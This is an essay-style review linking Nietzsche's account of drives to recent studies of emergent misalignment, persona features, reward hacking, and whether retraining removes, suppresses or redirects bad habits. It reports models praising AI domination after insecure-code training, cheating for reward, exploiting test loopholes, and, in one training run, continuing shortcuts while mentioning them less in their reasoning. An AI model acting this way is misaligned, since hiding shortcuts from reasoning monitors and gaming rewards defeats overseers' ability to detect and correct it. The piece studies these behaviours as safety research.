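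The researchers could measure bias only where they knew the right answer, and they don't think training had rewarded the wrong thing in these tasks. They say bias could come to dominate where training does reward the wrong thing. On open-ended safety questions, they measured only how much the answers varied. A model with one aim could still give widely varying answers, since drives, as Richardson says, reach the same result by different routes.

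### A bad habit that spreads

In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing code with security flaws without telling the user. Afterwards, the model sometimes praised the enslavement of humans by AI or gave dangerous advice in conversations unrelated to code. It gave such answers to a set of selected questions about 20 percent of the time, while the original model never did. When the users in the training examples asked for flawed code for a class on security, the trained model didn't give such answers in unrelated conversations.

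Most research on the mechanism suggests that the training led the model to play a different character, rather than creating a disposition to do harm that took control of its other dispositions. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) searched GPT-4o's internal activity for features, which are patterns that often have a recognizable meaning. The feature that most strongly pushed the original model toward misalignment was most active in quotations from morally questionable characters, so the study calls it a "toxic persona" and takes it to represent a whole character rather than one trait.

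In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62 percent of the time, and steering single features could return misaligned models almost to normal. When they searched a million web documents for the source of these features, they found stories about villains and domination.

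This would explain why the reason for the flawed code matters. Someone who hides a flaw from a user is probably untrustworthy in other ways, but a teacher who supplies flawed code for a class is not. *Alignment midtraining for animals* (2026) describes a related result by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that learned to cheat for reward became more broadly misaligned unless they had first been trained on documents that broke the association between such cheating and bad behavior. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), the effects of training on a bad character's answers spread further than those of training on merely incorrect answers, and the model's abilities stayed intact.

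The new character is sometimes more than a role. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) examined the direction in a model's activity that separates true statements from false ones. After the researchers trained a model to speak as someone like Darwin, this direction had a similarity of about 0.97 to the original, where 1 means identical. After training that caused emergent misalignment, the similarity was about 0.58. The researchers conclude that role-play selects a character, whereas emergent misalignment partly changes the model's view of the world.

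Other researchers doubt that the model acquires a new character. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), which favors an explanation based on character, discusses a rival account by Wyse and colleagues, who think the model has become more likely to follow instructions and to see hostile intentions in what users write. According to *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026), the training may instead damage the model's ability to keep characters distinct.

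A change of character still fits the evidence better than a new ruling drive. A ruling drive acts regularly, but Betley's model answered most of the selected questions normally. Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, also found that misalignment varies across questions. They could partly predict how a model would do on each question from its internal activity before the harmful training, which suggests that the training built on existing differences. A ruling drive would also direct other dispositions toward its goal. For instance, a model ruled by a wish to do harm might write excellent code for weeks to win a user's trust. Switching between villainous and helpful answers from one question to the next would do little to advance that goal.

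On the drive view, a character is an order of dispositions, some stronger than others. When a person changes, usually one drive comes to outrank others that remain. A single feature in a network, by contrast, seems able to replace much of the order at once, like a cue for an actor to play a different part. That would change a model's conduct broadly without making it any more unified.

*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* proposes an experiment to separate two of these explanations. Researchers would train a model on harmful examples while training it to keep the answers of the different characters it plays as distinct as before. If the assistant still became harmful, the change wouldn't depend on the model losing its ability to tell characters apart. Researchers could test for a ruling drive by checking whether a misaligned model gives up a small opportunity to do harm now for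 a larger one later.

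## Does further training remove, suppress or redirect a disposition?

Developers who find that a model has learned a bad habit, such as cheating on tests, usually train it further until the cheating stops. In Nietzsche's account, a person's drive may stop showing because it has withered, because another drive is blocking it, or because it is at work in some other activity. These cases should be easier to tell apart in networks, because researchers can copy a network, train each copy differently and compare the results. Applying this distinction to retraining is new, and the studies below weren't designed to test it.

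If training has removed a disposition, it shouldn't come back unless the network learns it again. Relearning alone is little evidence that the disposition survived, because training can teach a network almost anything. If the disposition was removed, the network should need about as much training to reacquire it as a similar network that never had it.

A suppressed disposition returns when conditions change. The change may be a task similar to those on which the network learned the disposition, or further training on something else. Relearning the disposition should also take less training than learning it from scratch.

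If training has redirected a disposition, it stays active but serves another aim. Disabling it should make the network worse at achieving that aim, which wouldn't happen if the disposition were only blocked.

### A thin change over an old ability

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023), in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, used small networks whose abilities they could specify in advance. They taught a network to count certain letters in a string, then fine-tuned it (trained it further) to count only the b's. In some of the fine-tuning data, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the network could get the right answer by counting the a's and adding one.

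Networks that had seen few b's before gentle fine-tuning seem to have kept their ability to count a's. Removing only 5 to 15 artificial neurons after fine-tuning improved their counting of a's again and made them worse at the new task. Jain and colleagues call the thin change made by this kind of fine-tuning a "wrapper".

They also trained small language models on children's stories, some with a plot twist, and then fine-tuned them not to write twists. One method cut the share of stories with a twist to 12 percent, the same rate as a control model that had never trained on twists. They then trained both models to write twists. After 30 steps, the fine-tuned model wrote them in 56 percent of its stories and the control in 31 percent. After 300 steps, the figures were 69 and 44 percent, and by 3,000 steps the control had caught up.

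The relearning test indicated that fine-tuning had suppressed the twists rather than removed them. But what survived may have been an ability more than a disposition. A man who gave up smoking twenty years ago could smoke again without lessons if someone paid him to, but that doesn't show he still craves cigarettes.

### Misconduct that survives in some contexts

*Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) reports the main results of a November 2025 Anthropic study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, in which models that had learned to cheat for reward also misbehaved more broadly. Ordinary safety training on chats reduced this broader misconduct to zero in chat-like tests, but up to 70 percent of the original effect remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

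Dubiński and colleagues produced the same pattern on purpose. They trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of which were fish recipes containing poison. The model gave no misaligned answers to a standard set of questions, but when they reworded a question about boredom to mention a fishing trip, 8.7 percent of its answers were misaligned. In another experiment, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code and then on 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless conversation. Misaligned answers nearly disappeared from the standard tests. In a format that resembled the code training, the rate was about ten times higher, though still only 0.41 percent.

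Training on bad examples may teach a model both a general tendency to misbehave and tendencies tied to particular contexts, and later training may reduce the general one without fully erasing the others. If so, nothing need be suppressing the misconduct in ordinary conversation, because the context doesn't activate it, much as a man who stays out of bars has no craving to fight there. This is closer to avoidance, one of the methods Nietzsche lists for fighting a drive, than to repression. But Nietzsche thinks that an unfed drive withers, whereas a network's weights stay the same between rounds of training, so a disposition can go unused for years without weakening.

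### Calling the shortcut permitted

MacDiarmid and colleagues also tried telling models during training that the shortcut was allowed. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this reduced the broader misalignment by 75 to 90 percent, and Anthropic has begun using the technique to train Claude. It is meant to keep the cheating from spreading into other misconduct, not to stop the cheating itself. Permission seems to change what the shortcut is associated with, much as custom can make the same drive feel like cowardice or humility. This is neither removal nor suppression, and it isn't redirection either, because the shortcut doesn't acquire a new aim.

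In the original work on emergent misalignment, models trained to write flawed code for a security class didn't misbehave elsewhere. But when Dubiński and colleagues retested this with GPT-4.1, 7.1 percent of its answers were misaligned when the question also mentioned preparing a class. For GPT-4o, the rate was only 0.3 percent.

In another experiment, they trained models to give answers that matched Hitler's biography when instructed to adopt an unexpected character in role-play. Without that instruction, most of the models rarely or never said they were Hitler, but some did when told never to adopt an unexpected character. Shared wording is a simpler explanation for this than a forbidden wish forcing its way out, because unrelated instructions with a few of the same words sometimes had the same effect.

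Dubiński and colleagues think permission worked better for Anthropic partly because its models trained on their own answers and wrote out their reasoning. Both practices reduced the problem in Dubiński and colleagues' tests. With DeepSeek-V3.1, for example, training on answers that included the reasoning lowered misalignment under the original instruction from 18.4 to 3.1 percent.

### How long suppression lasts

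The best recent evidence on durability comes from He, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*. They gave models one of two bad habits and compared ways of getting rid of it. One was the narrow habit of following a planted hint to a wrong answer on multiple-choice questions, and the other was the general misalignment that comes from training on insecure code.

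They tried having the model imitate good answers and rewarding it for producing good answers of its own. They also developed a method called PEARL, which often starts the model partway through an old bad answer and rewards it for finishing well. Afterwards they trained the models further, either on unrelated reasoning problems or on more of the bad examples. For the model GPT-OSS-20B, which had followed the hint 70.3 percent of the time and given misaligned answers 29.5 percent of the time, the results were:

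| | Imitation | Reward | PEARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follows the hint, right after suppression | 5.9% | 6.6% | 2.0% |
| After unrelated reasoning problems | 11.1% | 12.4% | 4.1% |
| After 2,000 examples of cheating | 35.5% | 36.3% | 21.8% |
| Gives misaligned answers, right after suppression | 3.8% | 3.2% | 1.0% |
| After 18,000 examples of insecure code | 14.8% | 6.3% | under 2% |

The second row fits suppression, because cheating roughly doubled after training that had nothing to do with cheating, while the broad habit hardly changed after the same training. The third row fits less well, because a suppressed habit should come back more easily than it first formed. The model followed such hints 26.1 percent of the time before it acquired the habit, and training on 2,000 examples raised this to 70.3 percent. After suppression, about as many bad examples brought it back only to between 22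 and 36 percent. This comparison is rough, since the two rounds of training may have differed in other ways.

Removal doesn't explain this either, because a network restored to its original state should pick up the habit as easily as it did the first time. The training seems to have added something that resists the habit, and PEARL, which gives the model practice at recovering from a bad start, added the most. But on the smaller Qwen3-4B, imitation protected better than PEARL against 2,000 examples of cheating.

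Reward alone didn't stop that smaller model from following the hint, which it still did 74.8 percent of the time. It gave so few good answers that the reward had little to strengthen. Training on unrelated reasoning problems then cut the rate to 5.2 percent, so further training can also weaken a behavior that a direct attempt failed to suppress.

Training can also strengthen a habit that developers want to remove. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to behave the same way when a request is reworded or its response is resampled. Suppose a model cheats on three of ten versions of a task. Training it to do what it usually does should reduce the cheating. If it cheats on eight of the ten, the same training may make it cheat on all of them.

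### Why a habit comes back

*Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) found that models trained to behave well tend to revert under further fine-tuning to the behavior they learned in pretraining, the first stage of training on huge amounts of text. The tendency was stronger in larger models and in those with more pretraining data. The return of an old behavior does not necessarily mean that a suppressed drive had been pushing for it.

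This explanation depends on amounts of data. If a model is pretrained on a million ordinary texts and then trained on a thousand examples of good conduct, a thousand bad examples would equal the good ones in number but be only a thousandth as many as the texts. They would therefore disturb what the model learned from the good examples far more than what it learned from the texts. The real imbalance is much larger. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026), which builds on this account, describes pretraining as exerting a "pull" and notes that models trained on more good examples behave better at first but deteriorate faster when they train on bad ones. The account doesn't require a drive that pushes harder the more firmly it is held down, although the behavior resembles one.

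Good conduct can also persist through further training. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models first for safety and then for helpfulness, and measured how much of the safety gain survived. For example, if a model scores 50 on safety after helpfulness training alone, 80 after safety training alone, and 74 after both in turn, then 24 of the 30 points gained remain, and persistence is 0.8. In the actual experiments, the helpfulness stage changed the models much less than the safety stage had, and in a few cases persistence was above 1, meaning that the helpfulness stage improved safety further. Since good conduct can survive later training too, survival alone does not show that a disposition has been repressed.

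### A shortcut the model stops mentioning

Training can also change what a model writes about a disposition without weakening the disposition. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026, quoted in Cheng 2026, *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*) analyzes a training run that put pressure directly on a model's written reasoning. Over the run, language about taking shortcuts to earn reward fell by 61 percent, while signs of the shortcuts themselves rose by 26 percent. The share of shortcuts that the model did not mention grew from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

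If the 26 percent means 126 shortcuts for every 100 before, the unmentioned ones rose from about 11 to 46, while those mentioned at all fell only from about 89 to 80. So the model mostly talked less about its shortcuts and took no fewer of them. In a comparable run without this pressure on the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start, which is good evidence that the pressure made the model mention them less. However, it was a small run and not part of any model that Google released.

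This looks more like repression than anything else in these studies, because something disappears from view and keeps working. But repression blocks a drive's expression, and here the model kept taking shortcuts. The pressure suppressed its habit of writing about them. The figures don't establish that the model was trying to hide anything. Training had penalized some words, and the model used them less. For a developer who reads the reasoning to catch cheating, the result is as bad as deliberate hiding.

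### Suppression without a rival drive

In these studies, the wish to fight a disposition comes from researchers and developers, who choose which answers to reward, not from a rival drive. They aren't there when the model is in use, so whatever still restrains the disposition must be in the model's weights. That restraint could be part of a rival disposition, and the resistance that PEARL produced is the best candidate. But the smoker's shame served his drive for his daughter's respect, and nobody has shown that a model's restraint serves any of the model's own aims. The model is closer to Nietzsche's criminal, whose fear of his own drives came from society.

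The retraining studies also show no sign of the frustration that Creasy expects repression to cause. A model that misbehaves when a question mentions fishing was not, as far as anyone can tell, trying to bring up the subject. Sofroniew and colleagues did find that activity for "desperate" rose as a model's programs kept failing, but the model was failing at an assigned task, and nothing was blocking an old habit.

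A better test would be to give a model with a suppressed habit a long task with no opportunity to act on it, and then offer one. If the habit were like hunger, the model should be more likely to take the opportunity after a longer wait, and it might start treating poor opportunities as good ones. If the habit only responds to cues, the length of the wait should make no difference. Until someone finds an effect like this, the evidence supports calling the change "suppression" but not "repression".

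### What redirection would look like

None of these experiments shows a redirected disposition, though the counting network comes close. It apparently kept counting a's and used the result to help report the number of b's. Removing a few neurons brought the old skill back into use. But counting a's was a task the network performed on request, and nothing suggests that it tended to count them otherwise.

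Jain and colleagues list three ways fine-tuning might deal with an unwanted ability: changing it slightly, deleting it, or amplifying the use of another ability. The third isn't necessarily redirection, because the amplified ability can override the unwanted one without making any use of it.

Suppose that a model has learned to look for loopholes in the tests of its programs and to exploit them. Developers then train it to report loopholes so that people can fix them. If it stops exploiting them and writes good reports, the old disposition may be working for a new aim, or the model may have learned a separate skill of reporting while something blocks the old disposition. Four findings together would favor redirection:

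- The internal activity that came before exploiting a loophole now comes before reporting one.
- Disabling that activity makes the reports worse.
- The model still searches for loopholes when nobody asks it to, and searches beyond what would earn reward.
- After unrelated training, it returns to exploiting loopholes less readily than a copy that developers trained only to stop.

The third finding corresponds to the sophisticated seducer, whose curiosity isn't satisfied with a convenient guess. Without this finding, the developers would have shown that the model reuses an old ability, as the counting network did, but not that a disposition has kept its character. The fourth finding would test the claim that sublimation is more stable than repression because the subordinate drive has an outlet. But if the developers closed that outlet by no longer rewarding reports, a model that was still good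 at finding loopholes might start using them again.
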